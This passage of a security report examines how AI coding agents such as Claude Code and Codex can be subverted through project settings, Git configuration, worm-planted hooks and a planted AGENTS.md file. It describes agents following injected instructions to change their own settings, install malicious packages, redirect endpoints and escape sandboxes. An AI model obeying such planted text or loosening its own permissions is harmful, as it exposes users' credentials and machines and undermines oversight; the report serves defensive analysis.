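Programs normally load their configuration first because it determines how they should behave, so a programmer can easily put the trust dialog after that step. If some of the configuration comes from the folder the user is being asked to trust, then by the time the dialog appears, the program has already relied on files that the user may reject. Both CVEs in Check Point's report come from this mistake.

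NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw from March 2026 in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.53. These versions determined their permission mode from the settings files, including the project's, before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A project could select the mode that skips approval prompts, and the dialog would never appear, so the user wouldn't have known there was anything to refuse. The entry gives the flaw a score of 7.7.

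By then, Anthropic had fixed the same ordering problem in several other places. Nizry found that a setting for fetching credentials and at least one kind of hook could run a project's commands before the dialog. Clearer wording in the dialog couldn't have stopped that hook, since it ran before the user answered. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a less obvious case involving Yarn, a program that installs software packages. At startup, Claude Code ran Yarn to get its version number, and Yarn loaded code that the project's Yarn configuration specified.

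OpenAI made the same mistake in Codex CLI. Versions up to 0.23.0 loaded a project's settings and started its MCP commands without asking for confirmation, according to *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The entry lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Nizry recommends moving anything that executes commands or loads risky settings to after the user's approval, so that the approval becomes a "hard-gate". Together with the individual fixes, that implies roughly this order:

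1. Load the built-in defaults, the managed settings and the user's own settings. Leave the project's settings out.
2. Check whether the user has already trusted the folder, using a record stored outside the project. Nothing in the project should influence this check, as it did in CVE-2026-33068.
3. If the folder is new, read the project's settings purely as text, in order to describe them. The dialog can then list the hooks and MCP servers that would start and any change of endpoint.
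4. Wait for the answer. Until it comes, send no requests, and start no other program that takes its configuration from the folder.
5. If the user declines, quit or continue without the project's settings.
6. If the user accepts, apply the settings that a project is allowed to control. Only then run hooks, start servers and contact the model.

Rules that only restrict the agent, such as a project's deny rules, can safely apply before the user agrees. Claude Code never lets projects control some settings, even after the user agrees. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Code doesn't read custom rules for auto mode's reviewing model from shared project settings. Anthropic also says that a project can choose the folder for the agent's saved memory only after the user has accepted the dialog.

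Google's Gemini CLI follows the order fairly completely. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a restricted mode for folders that the user has declined to trust, in which the agent loads neither the project's settings file nor its environment variables. The agent saves the user's answer in a central file in their own account, but that file is also a persisted setting. A user who trusts a parent folder also trusts everything inside it, including projects they download there later.

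### Commands in Git's configuration

The instruction to start no other program is harder to follow than it looks, because agents run Git in the background, often at startup, to tell the model which branch the user is on and what they have edited. On 1 September 2026 the company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line agents, all caused by running Git too early or with too few safeguards. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that a repository has its own Git configuration, which can name a command for Git to run when it checks which files have changed. When the agents made this check, Git ran the named command with the user's full access, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

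In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, this happened before the user had accepted the trust dialog. In Qwen Code it happened before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build it happened at the first keystroke. Goose was affected only when the user ran its code review command, but it still showed no trust prompt.

An ordinary clone doesn't copy the source repository's Git configuration, so the attacker has to send the victim the project as a set of files, for instance in a zip archive or on a shared drive. The flaws Check Point reported didn't have this limit, because a clone copies Claude Code's project settings like any other file. Even so, clients, contractors and job applicants do send code as archives, as Heaton (2026) points out in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*. Heaton found no reports that anyone had exploited the flaws by 9 September.

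*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, a blog post by the developer paddo (2026), collects the vendors' responses. The table combines them with the versions given in The Hacker News.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status on 1 September 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | OpenAI published three CVE records | Fixed; 0.131.0 for the command-line version |
| goose | Developers acknowledged the flaw; GitHub assigned a CVE and a score of 7.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
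| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at startup | Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, in its cloud review command | Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba accepted the report | Open |
| Grok Build | xAI closed the report as a duplicate of one it had marked "informative" | Open |
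| Hermes Agent | No assessment after six attempts at contact | Open |

Duplicate reports suggest that several people found the same flaws independently. OpenAI credited three unrelated research groups, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) traces one of the Codex flaws to Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. Attackers could presumably have found these flaws too.

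Microsoft had already fixed the same problem in VS Code in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusted the folder. In November 2025, version 2.0.34 of Claude Code stopped running one Git command before the trust dialog. Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five others, one of which could also cause a project's code to run. Anthropic fixed that by version 2.0.71, but in June 2026 Manifold found the original behaviour again in version 2.1.193.

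paddo's explanation is that Anthropic's latest fix doesn't make Git wait for the user's trust. Instead, Claude Code switches off dangerous Git settings each time it calls Git, so a programmer who adds a feature has to remember to do the same. The cloud review command apparently lacked that protection for at least one setting. This is an inference from Manifold's description and not from Anthropic's code, though it would account for a new path appearing after the old one had closed. paddo also tested the startup flaw on version 2.1.259, in the mode that answers a single prompt and exits, and the planted command did not run.

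OpenAI seems to have thought about the problem similarly. Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* reproduces OpenAI's description of one flaw, which it attributes to Codex collecting information from Git without disabling a particular setting. The other two records each concern a different Git setting, and Git has many more. Disabling them one at a time is still worth doing, since a user who trusts a folder may not expect a status check to run a program. But running Git only after the user consents would protect a user who declines even from settings nobody has thought to disable.

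### What an injected edit would inherit

An agent that follows a planted instruction could write the same kinds of settings that these hostile projects contained, and those settings would have the same authority.

The safe startup order offers less protection here because the injected agent is usually working in a folder that the user has already trusted, perhaps months earlier. The user has therefore already answered the dialog, and whether a later change should bring it back is a separate question. As with Copilot, the new setting may also take effect without a restart.

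MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*, another of OpenAI's records for Codex, describes the combination. If its filesystem sandbox didn't block writes to its configuration, an agent following a malicious repository's instructions could change that configuration without approval and later start an attacker's MCP server from it.

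## Have attackers used agent settings in practice?

Attackers have used agent and editor settings since at least the spring of 2026, mostly to restart malware whenever a developer begins work. In the well-documented cases, either malware wrote the settings or they came with a project. Public reports up to early December 2026 describe in detail only one case, outside of tests, where attackers planted text instructing an agent to change its own settings. A security product interrupted that attack.

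| Date in 2026 | What happened | Route into the settings |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 19 March | Google's malware scanner received a malicious editor task from a fake coding test | Arrived with the project |
| 12 May | Google described two settings files that send Claude Code's requests to third parties | Unclear |
| May | The worm Mini Shai-Hulud added startup hooks on developers' machines and in their repositories | Malware, then arrival with the project |
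| 5 June | Someone used a stolen account to add similar settings to a Microsoft repository, in the Miasma campaign | Arrived with the project |
| June | Hades, a later version of the worm, spread through Python packages and repositories | Malware, then arrival with the project |
| 22 October | Forever Security reported a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder | Injected agent |

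### A fake coding test and two redirected endpoints

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes suspicious files that people submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. One was an editor settings file from a project presented as a coding challenge. When someone opened the folder in an editor such as VS Code, the file could start a task that downloaded code and ran it in memory. The editor itself ran the task, so no model had to follow an instruction. Antivirus engines missed the file for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking. The downloaded scripts resembled those used in campaigns that lure IT workers with fake technical tests and that researchers often attribute to North Korea.

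The evidence about Claude Code is harder to interpret. Google found two unrelated settings files that replaced Anthropic's address with a third party's and supplied an API key. One of the addresses belonged to a seller that had no verifiable legal entity and accepted only cryptocurrency. The settings file with that address also switched off error reports and cost warnings. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra consider such files as dangerous as traditional malware.

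But a cut-price reseller of model access might give its customers a very similar file to install knowingly. One of the addresses ends in ".cheap", and Google reports no victim and no theft. The files are therefore weak evidence that attackers have been changing endpoints without users' knowledge. A reseller's customers would still be taking a serious risk, because the seller could read every prompt and all the source code the agent sends.

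### Worms that restart with the agent

A supply-chain worm steals a developer's credentials, uses them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, and then does the same to people who install them. Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades are related worms that attack npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group TeamPCP publicly released Mini Shai-Hulud's code in mid-May, and Miasma appears to be a variant of it. Anyone could have adapted the code after that, so the three worms may have different operators.

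Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* calls the worm the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through such agents. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes how it searches a developer's home folder for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents, and adds a startup hook. It keeps any existing hooks, so the developer's own setup continues to work. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, reports that the later version looks for fourteen agents and similar systems, and explains how the infection spreads:

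1. A developer installs an infected package or opens an infected repository, and the malware runs with the developer's own access.
2. The malware steals passwords, keys and tokens, including the token for the developer's GitHub account.
3. It finds every repository that the token can change and adds agent and editor settings to them.
4. A colleague copies one of these repositories and opens it. The settings start the malware, which then steals the colleague's credentials.

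The worm therefore uses two of the three routes. Malware changes the user's settings directly on the first machine, and malicious settings reach the colleague's machine with the project. The colleague may never have installed an infected package, so a tool that only checks packages could miss the attack.

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code run the saved command themselves. For Cursor, the worm adds an instruction file, so the attack works only if the model follows the instructions and runs the malware. Fogel points out that this is prompt injection, which needs a different defence. The planted text still instructs the model to run a program rather than to change a setting.

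Armor explains that in earlier attacks of this kind, removing the infected package removed the threat. Uninstalling a package doesn't remove a hook from an agent's settings, so the next session starts the malware again. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* adds that the hooks survive a computer restart. According to Backslash Security, the worm commits its files to every branch it can reach. A team that cleans only the main branch could therefore bring the hook back by switching to another branch.

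Fogel describes a hook that runs without asking the user, while SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* says that most tools first ask the user to trust the folder. Both can be right, because a user who trusted a folder months ago may not be asked again after pulling the hostile change into it. Fogel doubts that asking helps much even in a new folder, since developers readily trust their own company's repositories and the worm uses a colleague's stolen account.

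SafeDep found that the campaign also used the settings of npm, Composer and Bundler, which are package managers and don't use AI. The attackers seem to have treated coding agents like any other program that runs saved commands.

### What the different counts measure

News coverage of Miasma often cites 73 Microsoft repositories, the number GitHub disabled across four of Microsoft's GitHub organisations within 105 seconds on 5 June 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists them all: 49 under Azure, 13 under Azure-Samples, 10 under microsoft and 1 under MicrosoftDocs. Pires, Zi and colleagues describe all 73 as compromised in their headline, *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*, and Fogel writes that the worm reached them all.

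Published evidence of planted settings exists for only one of the 73, Azure's durabletask. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a commit, made from a contributor's stolen account, that added five files: the malware and a settings or instruction file for each of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. The commit changed no source code, although its description mentioned a code change. Attackers had compromised the same account before they published infected versions of the durabletask package on 19 May.

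GitHub may have disabled the other 72 as a precaution. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". OpenSourceMalware thinks GitHub chose repositories by organisation and ownership, since even documentation for Windows drivers was included. One disabled repository contained a tool that other companies' deployment pipelines load directly from GitHub, so those pipelines stopped working. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* reports that Microsoft notified a "small number" of customers who may have downloaded affected tools.

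The campaign also had targets other than Microsoft. SafeDep counts 121 affected repositories in total by 6 June. In one incident, someone added the same malicious commit to five of developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu's repositories within 49 seconds.

The package counts are confusing because some sources count packages and others count versions. For Hades, a second article in The Hacker News (2026) counts 19 packages and Fogel counts about 37 releases. These figures are consistent, since the list published by Orca Security shows two malicious versions of most packages. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* then reports six packages infected in under a minute on 8 June. Boychenko, in *PyPI Supply Chain Attacks Expand*, counts 23 further package versions, probably including versions of those six packages.

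| Figure | What it counts | Source |
| :- | :- | :- |
| More than 170 packages, in over 400 versions | Mini Shai-Hulud on npm and PyPI | Armor |
| 317 packages | A separate npm wave that lasted 22 minutes on 19 May | Armor |
| 32 | Miasma in Red Hat's npm packages | OpenSourceMalware counts packages; ITPro gives the same number for versions |
| 19 packages, in about 37 releases | The first reported Hades wave on PyPI | The Hacker News; Fogel |
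| 23 package versions | Further PyPI infections | Boychenko |
| 121 repositories | Repositories affected by Miasma | SafeDep |
| 73 repositories | Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled | OpenSourceMalware |
| 95 repositories | Public repositories holding secrets stolen by Miasma and Hades | The Hacker News |

Securitricks' *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* (2026) gives a combined total of 471 affected items on npm and PyPI by 9 June. That total can't cover every wave, because Armor's two figures add up to more. None of these counts measures how many people's agent settings the worms changed, because an infected package can steal credentials from a developer who has never installed an agent.

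### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's software for monitoring AI agents stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which Gal Weizman and Omer Samet published on 22 October, traces the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

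The monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, but the agent may already have changed its settings by then. In the company's later tests, Codex changed its settings before installing the package (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). It is unclear whether this also happened on the customer's machine, so the case is firm evidence of an attempt but not of a successful change.

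Nobody knows how the file got there. Weizman and Samet showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. In tests by the news site BleepingComputer, Chrome, Edge and Firefox allowed this by default but showed a download notification, while Brave asked the user first (reported in David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). A website is therefore a plausible source, but there is no evidence that one delivered this file.

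The attack also requires someone to run an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever says about half of its customers do this. Those customers are companies, and a company may count even if only one employee does it, so the figure is little help in estimating how many developers work this way. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

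#### What the company reproduced

Weizman and Samet ran the customer's file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine. They wrote a different file for Claude Code, and anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) notes that nobody found that version on a customer's computer.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Instruction file | The attacker's own AGENTS.md | A CLAUDE.md written by the researchers |
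| Changed setting | An MCP server entry for the whole computer | The endpoint in the project's settings |
| Success rate | Over 90% for running the attacker's program | About 50% for changing the endpoint |
| Effect on later sessions | Codex starts the attacker's command in any project | Claude Code sends its requests and login token to the researchers' server |

Most of the Codex tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The success rate is close to the roughly 92% that *IssueTrojanBench* implies for OpenAI's models when the attack targets configuration.

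KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that the researchers used the captured Claude token to gain access as the user. Their server could also answer in place of the model and request shell commands in the next session, which goes further than Donenfeld and Vanunu's demonstration. In about a fifth of attempts, they got code to run in the same session.

The two main success rates come from tests using different files with different goals, so they don't show that Codex is nearly twice as easy to attack. Weizman and Samet did find Claude much harder to fool. Claude Code normally asks for approval before making such a change, and the model often refuses suspicious ones. KIberblick credits the approval prompt with stopping half of the attacks, but the model presumably stopped some of them itself.

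### Is there really nothing to patch?

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is doing what its makers intended. They compare it to a browser displaying a phishing page. They think the danger comes from trusting a folder that websites can write to. Vendors have similarly defended letting trust in a folder persist. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* says that three of them closed its reports on the subject because they consider the behaviour intended.

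The argument is persuasive about reading the file, since developers want agents to follow instruction files and a model can't reliably tell a helpful file from a hostile one. But the attack lasted because Codex also changed a setting that applied to every project on the computer. OpenAI could block that change, or require approval for it, while still letting Codex read instruction files.

OpenAI has already treated a very similar problem in Codex, where the instructions came from a repository, as a vulnerability (CVE-2026-19591). It would be odd not to do the same when the instructions come from the Downloads folder.

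The comparison with browsers also does little to support Forever's argument. Browser makers responded to phishing by adding warnings about known phishing sites, even though browsers are meant to display pages. Weizman and Samet themselves point out that operating systems now stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it. Those protections don't cover text files, but somebody could extend them.

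A company that sells monitoring also stands to benefit from the claim that no patch is possible, and KIberblick describes the post as partly advertising. The advice not to start an agent in Downloads is still useful, especially as neither vendor had publicly responded by 2 November.

### Cleaning up after a settings change

Deleting a hostile instruction file doesn't reverse what an agent did after reading it. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) advises users to remove the changed settings by hand and replace their tokens. The order matters because, according to Fogel, some versions of the worm install a background service that deletes the user's home folder if the stolen GitHub token stops working.

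By contrast, Tenable tells developers to replace GitHub tokens immediately after installing anything from an untrusted npm package, without waiting to confirm an infection. Acting quickly does limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but Fogel's order is safer where this worm may still be active, because disconnecting the machine and removing the service before replacing the token should take less time than recovering a deleted home folder.

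The advice from Fogel and KIberblick, together with how hooks and endpoints work, suggests roughly this sequence:

1. If the worm may be present, disconnect the computer from the network and remove the worm's background services before revoking any token.
2. Keep the agents closed and read their settings in a plain text editor. Starting a session to investigate could run the hook again.
3. Check the user and project settings of every installed agent for unfamiliar hooks, MCP servers, allowed commands and endpoints. Check the editor's automatic tasks and the instruction files too.
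4. Look through every branch of any repository that the stolen token could change.
5. Replace the credentials once the settings are clean. An agent that still has the attacker's endpoint would send the new token there as well.

These steps may not be enough if malware has run. Forever says that a computer on which function-color was installed should count as compromised, so a clean settings file doesn't prove that the attacker is gone.

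### Why injected changes are thinly documented

The evidence that malware uses agent settings to persist is strong. Several security companies analysed the worms, and Florescu reached similar conclusions after decrypting the malware from his own repositories. The best evidence that prompt injection has made an agent change its settings in a real attack is one file from one of Forever's customers.

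Attackers who can already run malware may have little reason to use injection, since a program can reliably edit a settings file, while a model sometimes refuses. Malware can also persist without changing an agent's permissions. On 29 October 2026, someone published a backdoored version of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000, according to anoni.net. The malware ran as soon as the extension loaded and tried to set up remote access to the computer, without needing a hook or a planted instruction.

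Injected changes may also be more common than the reports suggest, because they are hard to tell apart from ordinary approvals. Forever investigated its case because an alert went off when the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious. If the planted file had only added a command to the allowed list, that alert would not have gone off.

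## Which settings should an agent be unable to write?

An agent that follows a planted instruction can loosen its own permissions only if it can write to the file that holds them. If the system blocks that write regardless of what the model has read, the protection doesn't depend on the user noticing the attack. But the system must still allow the changes users want, a difficulty computer scientists faced long before AI agents existed.

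### The Biba integrity model

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Ken Biba wrote for a US Air Force project, covers how to prevent sabotage by stopping untrustworthy programs and data from corrupting trustworthy ones. Early research on secure military computers had dealt mostly with secrecy.

Biba gave every subject (a running program) and every object (such as a file) an integrity level. An object's level depends on how much damage someone could do by tampering with it. A subject's level depends on how trustworthy its user is, and should be no higher than its task requires.

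Under the basic rule, a subject may write only to objects at its own integrity level or below (i(o) ≤ i(s), where i(s) is the subject's level and i(o) the object's). This stops a low-integrity program from overwriting a high-integrity file, but it doesn't stop a high-integrity program from reading bad data and then doing the damage itself, which is what happens in prompt injection.

Biba proposed three policies that share this rule for writing but treat reading differently:

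- Low-water mark: a subject may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. After it reads an object, its new level is min(i(s), i(o)).
- Ring: a subject may read anything and keeps its level. The program itself has to check what it reads.
- Strict integrity: a subject may not read anything below its own level.

According to Young's *Modeling Integrity*, only strict integrity had much lasting influence, and it is what people usually mean by "the Biba model". It suits agents badly because an agent that couldn't read outside text would be of little use. The low-water mark is closer to what an agent needs, and is very nearly the rule of thumb that David C passed on in 2025, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

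The low-water mark also covers indirect routes, where information passes from file to file through several programs. After a program reads a file, its level is no higher than the file's, and it can write only at its own level or below, so the information's level can never rise along the way. If an agent copies planted text into its notes on Monday, that text still can't reach the approval settings when another session reads the notes on Wednesday. A similar rule stops a program from calling on a higher-level program to act for it, so an agent couldn't avoid the limit by asking a more trusted one.

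### A worked example

The approval settings could have level 3, the project's source code level 2 and outside web pages level 1. If a user asks the agent to look up an error message and fix the bug, the agent starts at level 3 because it is acting for the user.

| What the agent tries to do | Level of the page or file | Agent's level before | Outcome |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| Read an outside web page about the error | 1 | 3 | Allowed; the agent drops to level 1 |
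| Turn on auto-approve mode, as text planted in the page instructs | 3 | 1 | Refused |
| Add the test command to the allowed list, as the user asks | 3 | 1 | Refused |
| Save the bug fix in the source code | 2 | 1 | Refused |

The system stops the attack without working out whether the page was hostile. But it also refuses the user's own request, because it doesn't check who wanted the change. MITRE concedes that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by restarting. Here, the user would have to open a new session and change the settings before the agent read anything else.

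The last row is worse, since an agent that can't fix a bug after looking it up has failed at its main job. A designer could lower the source code to level 1. But the agent would then drop to level 1 whenever it read any code, which it does early in almost every task, so in practice it could never write to its settings. There would then be little reason to track its level, and the designer could keep the agent at the bottom, as in the ring policy.

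This is roughly what vendors have built. The agent can read anything and edit the code, but it either can't change its settings or needs separate approval to do so. Planted text can still influence what the agent writes, so the developer has to review the code.

A fixed rule also makes a refused settings change less of a nuisance, because the user, who is no less trustworthy after the agent has read a web page, can still make the change by hand. Claude Code, for example, has a dialog for adding and removing permission rules.

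MITRE also describes a version that blocks nothing and only keeps records. Each file gets a "corruption level" that records the least trustworthy information that could have influenced it. Claude Code's allow rules have no such record. If each rule noted whether the session had already read an outside web page when it saved the rule, a later reviewer could check those rules first.

### What belongs at the top level

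Biba sets a file's integrity level by the damage that tampering with it could do. By that test, every grant belongs at the highest level, from allowed commands to endpoint settings. The record of which folders the user trusts also belongs there, since an agent that could edit it could approve a project on the user's behalf. The sandbox's configuration and the settings of any other agent on the machine need the same level.

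Instruction files are a harder case because they don't grant permissions themselves. How safe it is to leave them writable depends on what the agent is already allowed to do without asking.

### How Claude Code protects its settings

Claude Code has two separate protections. It needs both, according to a guide from the University of Vermont, because the agent can reach the same file through its built-in editing tools or through a shell command, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

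The first protection is a list of paths that the software treats specially, including the project's `.claude` folder and the file that defines its MCP servers. Anthropic describes what happens when the agent tries to write to one of them:

| Mode | Write to a protected path |
| :- | :- |
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The user gets a prompt |
| Auto mode | A second model decides |
| Only pre-approved actions | Refused |
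| Approval prompts skipped | Allowed |

Allow rules don't change these outcomes, so a saved rule that permits every edit in the settings folder doesn't skip the check.

Because sessions normally start in auto mode, this protection usually depends on another model's judgement. Anthropic has tried to keep planted text away from that model. When Claude Code sends its own review requests, it leaves out the results of tool calls, so the contents of a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. This resembles Biba's strict integrity policy, applied to the reviewer instead of the agent. But the reviewer still sees the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's proposed actions, and planted text may have influenced both.

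According to Anthropic, users who want a firmer rule have two options. In a restricted session, the reviewing model can't approve writes to protected paths. A separate setting blocks writes outside the working directories and prevents Claude Code's editing tools from changing settings files in any mode.

In modes that ask the user, the prompt can weaken these protections by offering to allow edits to the settings folder for the rest of the session. If someone accepts because they want help with one hook, text the agent reads later in the session could lead it to change other settings in that folder. The low-water mark would be useful here, since the permission could lapse as soon as the agent read something from outside.

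### What the sandbox adds

The second protection is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a running shell command can do. Claude Code can also write rules about the text of commands, but Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary, because a differently worded command can start the same program. A sandbox doesn't depend on a command's wording, because the operating system checks each write when the command attempts it.

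Anthropic lists files that stay read-only even in folders where commands may otherwise write. They include Claude Code's settings, hooks, skills and MCP file, along with shell startup files, VS Code's project folder, and Git's hooks and configuration. The user can't exempt a single path and can lift the protection only by switching off the sandbox's control over files altogether, which a project can't do.

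The protection also has to cover settings files that don't exist yet, as Cursor's 2025 flaw showed. On Linux, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file where the missing file would be while a command runs, then removes it.

These measures sometimes get in the user's way. A Git merge fails if it needs to replace a protected file, so the user has to run the merge themselves or let the agent run it outside the sandbox. If a session ends abruptly, the empty placeholder files can stay behind, and the user's next "don't ask again" choice may not be saved. Both problems are small compared with a hijacked settings file, but a developer who runs into them often may be tempted to turn the sandbox off.

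A bigger weakness is how much the user has to set up:

- The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has told it to exit instead.
- The sandbox covers only shell commands. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access.
- The agent may retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and an existing allow rule for that command approves the retry without a prompt. A strict mode turns these retries off.

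Running the whole program in a sandbox or container would also restrict its editing tools and hooks. But the program needs to save its own settings, so Anthropic tells users of its sandbox runtime to leave Claude Code's configuration paths writable. The outer sandbox or container then protects the rest of the machine but not the settings, and it works best with the protections inside it.

### How Codex does it

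OpenAI's Codex comes closer to a fixed rule by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that is on from the start and normally limits writes to the current workspace. Within the workspace, the `.codex` and `.agents` folders and everything in them are read-only if the folders exist. Git's data is read-only too. A user can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox, so the write protection doesn't depend on anyone answering the prompts. A separate full-access mode removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

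Users can also define their own permission profiles, a feature that was still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends building on a standard profile, because the new one then inherits the protection for `.codex` unless the user explicitly overrides it. Profiles don't combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains an older setting, Codex normally ignores the chosen profile, so a user who forgot an old line could be working under different limits from the ones they expect.

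Documented protection doesn't always hold. CVE-2026-19591 was a gap in it, and in Forever Security's tests Codex changed an MCP entry that applied to the whole computer. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that Codex asks before editing files outside the workspace, though the tests may have used different permissions or a way of writing to the file that the statement doesn't cover. An administrator should test such a write on their own setup before relying on the documentation.

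### Rules that only an administrator can change

MITRE distinguishes mandatory rules, which nobody using the system can change, from discretionary rules, which users can adjust as they work. An agent's saved approvals are discretionary, while managed settings come closest to mandatory rules.

When an administrator sets an on/off option in Claude Code, such as requiring the sandbox, the administrator's value takes precedence. But Claude Code combines list entries from all the settings files, so a developer can add to an administrator's list of readable folders unless the administrator also locks it. Some lists have no such lock, including the list of commands that may run outside the sandbox. An administrator who writes a short list of exceptions may not realize that developers can add to it.

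Codex lets an administrator set a stricter kind of list, which names the permission profiles that users may select. Codex then refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions. The administrator has to add each useful new profile to the list, but forgetting one leaves users with too little access instead of too much.

Where managed settings are stored also matters. When an organisation delivers them from Anthropic's server, Claude Code keeps a copy in the user's own configuration folder. Anthropic includes that copy and the signature file beside it in its list of protected paths. Settings that device-management software installs with administrator rights should be harder to tamper with, particularly for malware running under the user's account.

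### Project settings that can only restrict

A project's settings may come from a stranger, so a sensible policy is to let those settings remove permissions but never add any. A hostile deny rule can be annoying, for instance by blocking the project's tests, but it can't give the attacker new access.

Claude Code follows this rule for the files and environment variables it hides from sandboxed commands. Any settings file can add to the list of hidden credentials but can't remove an entry that another file added. A project can't turn on auto mode either.

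Claude Code still lets a project loosen some other restrictions. Project settings take precedence over the user's, so a shared project file can start sessions in the mode that accepts edits automatically, even if the user has chosen manual approval. A project can also exempt commands from the sandbox, unless an administrator requires the sandbox in a way that rules this out. A team may want both options for convenience.

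Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could override a user's ban on retries outside the sandbox. Mistakes like this come from the usual precedence rule, in which the more specific file overrides the more general one. That rule works well for preferences such as tab width, but for permissions the software should keep the stricter value.

A vendor that wants a restrict-only rule has to consider what each setting does, because a setting's name doesn't always show that it grants something. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, the port number for a custom proxy looks like a technical detail, but setting it makes Claude Code stop applying its own list of allowed domains to traffic that goes through that proxy and rely on the proxy to filter it. Claude Code now ignores a port set by a project when an administrator requires the sandbox or when certain network restrictions apply, but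 otherwise accepts one from any settings file.

### How five agents compare

Anthropic and OpenAI document their write protection in detail. The rows for the other three agents are based on the vendors' fixes and the security reports discussed earlier, so those products may have protections that the table doesn't list.

| Agent | The agent's writes to its own settings | Settings that arrive with a project |
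| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Editing tools: a prompt, a reviewing model, a refusal or no check, depending on the mode. Shell commands: blocked by a sandbox that is off by default | Can't turn on auto mode or skip approval prompts; can add allow rules and MCP servers after folder trust |
| Codex | Blocked in the project by a sandbox that is on by default; writes outside the workspace need approval | Versions up to 0.23.0 started MCP servers without asking |
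| VS Code with Copilot | Microsoft closed the 2025 route without describing the fix | Copilot's command-line version started MCP servers once the user trusted the folder |
| Cursor | The 2025 patch apparently added approval for creating the MCP settings file | The command-line version started MCP servers once the user trusted the folder |
| Gemini CLI | The record of trusted folders is in the user's account, outside the project | Ignored in folders the user declines to trust; MCP servers start after trust |

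Making the project's settings file read-only would have stopped the Copilot attack (CVE-2025-53773) at its first step. It would have helped less against the Amp flaw, where the agent edited settings in the user's account, so a vendor has to protect both project and user settings.

### Files that other programs read as settings

Protecting files by name works only if someone thinks to list every file that needs protection. Hardy warned in 1988 that such lists keep growing. Anthropic's list already has entries for software other than its own, including package managers, build tools and a text-search program. Between September and November 2026, the published list gained five kinds of entry, including files the user names when starting a session and any file that a settings file links to. The published exceptions for the `.claude` folder also grew, from one to at least five.

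In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that agents could escape their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs outside later ran.

A complete list probably isn't possible. Many ordinary project files contain commands that builds or tests run, and an agent that couldn't edit those files couldn't do much programming. It is more realistic to protect the files that programs run or apply without a user asking, and to run builds and tests inside the sandbox.

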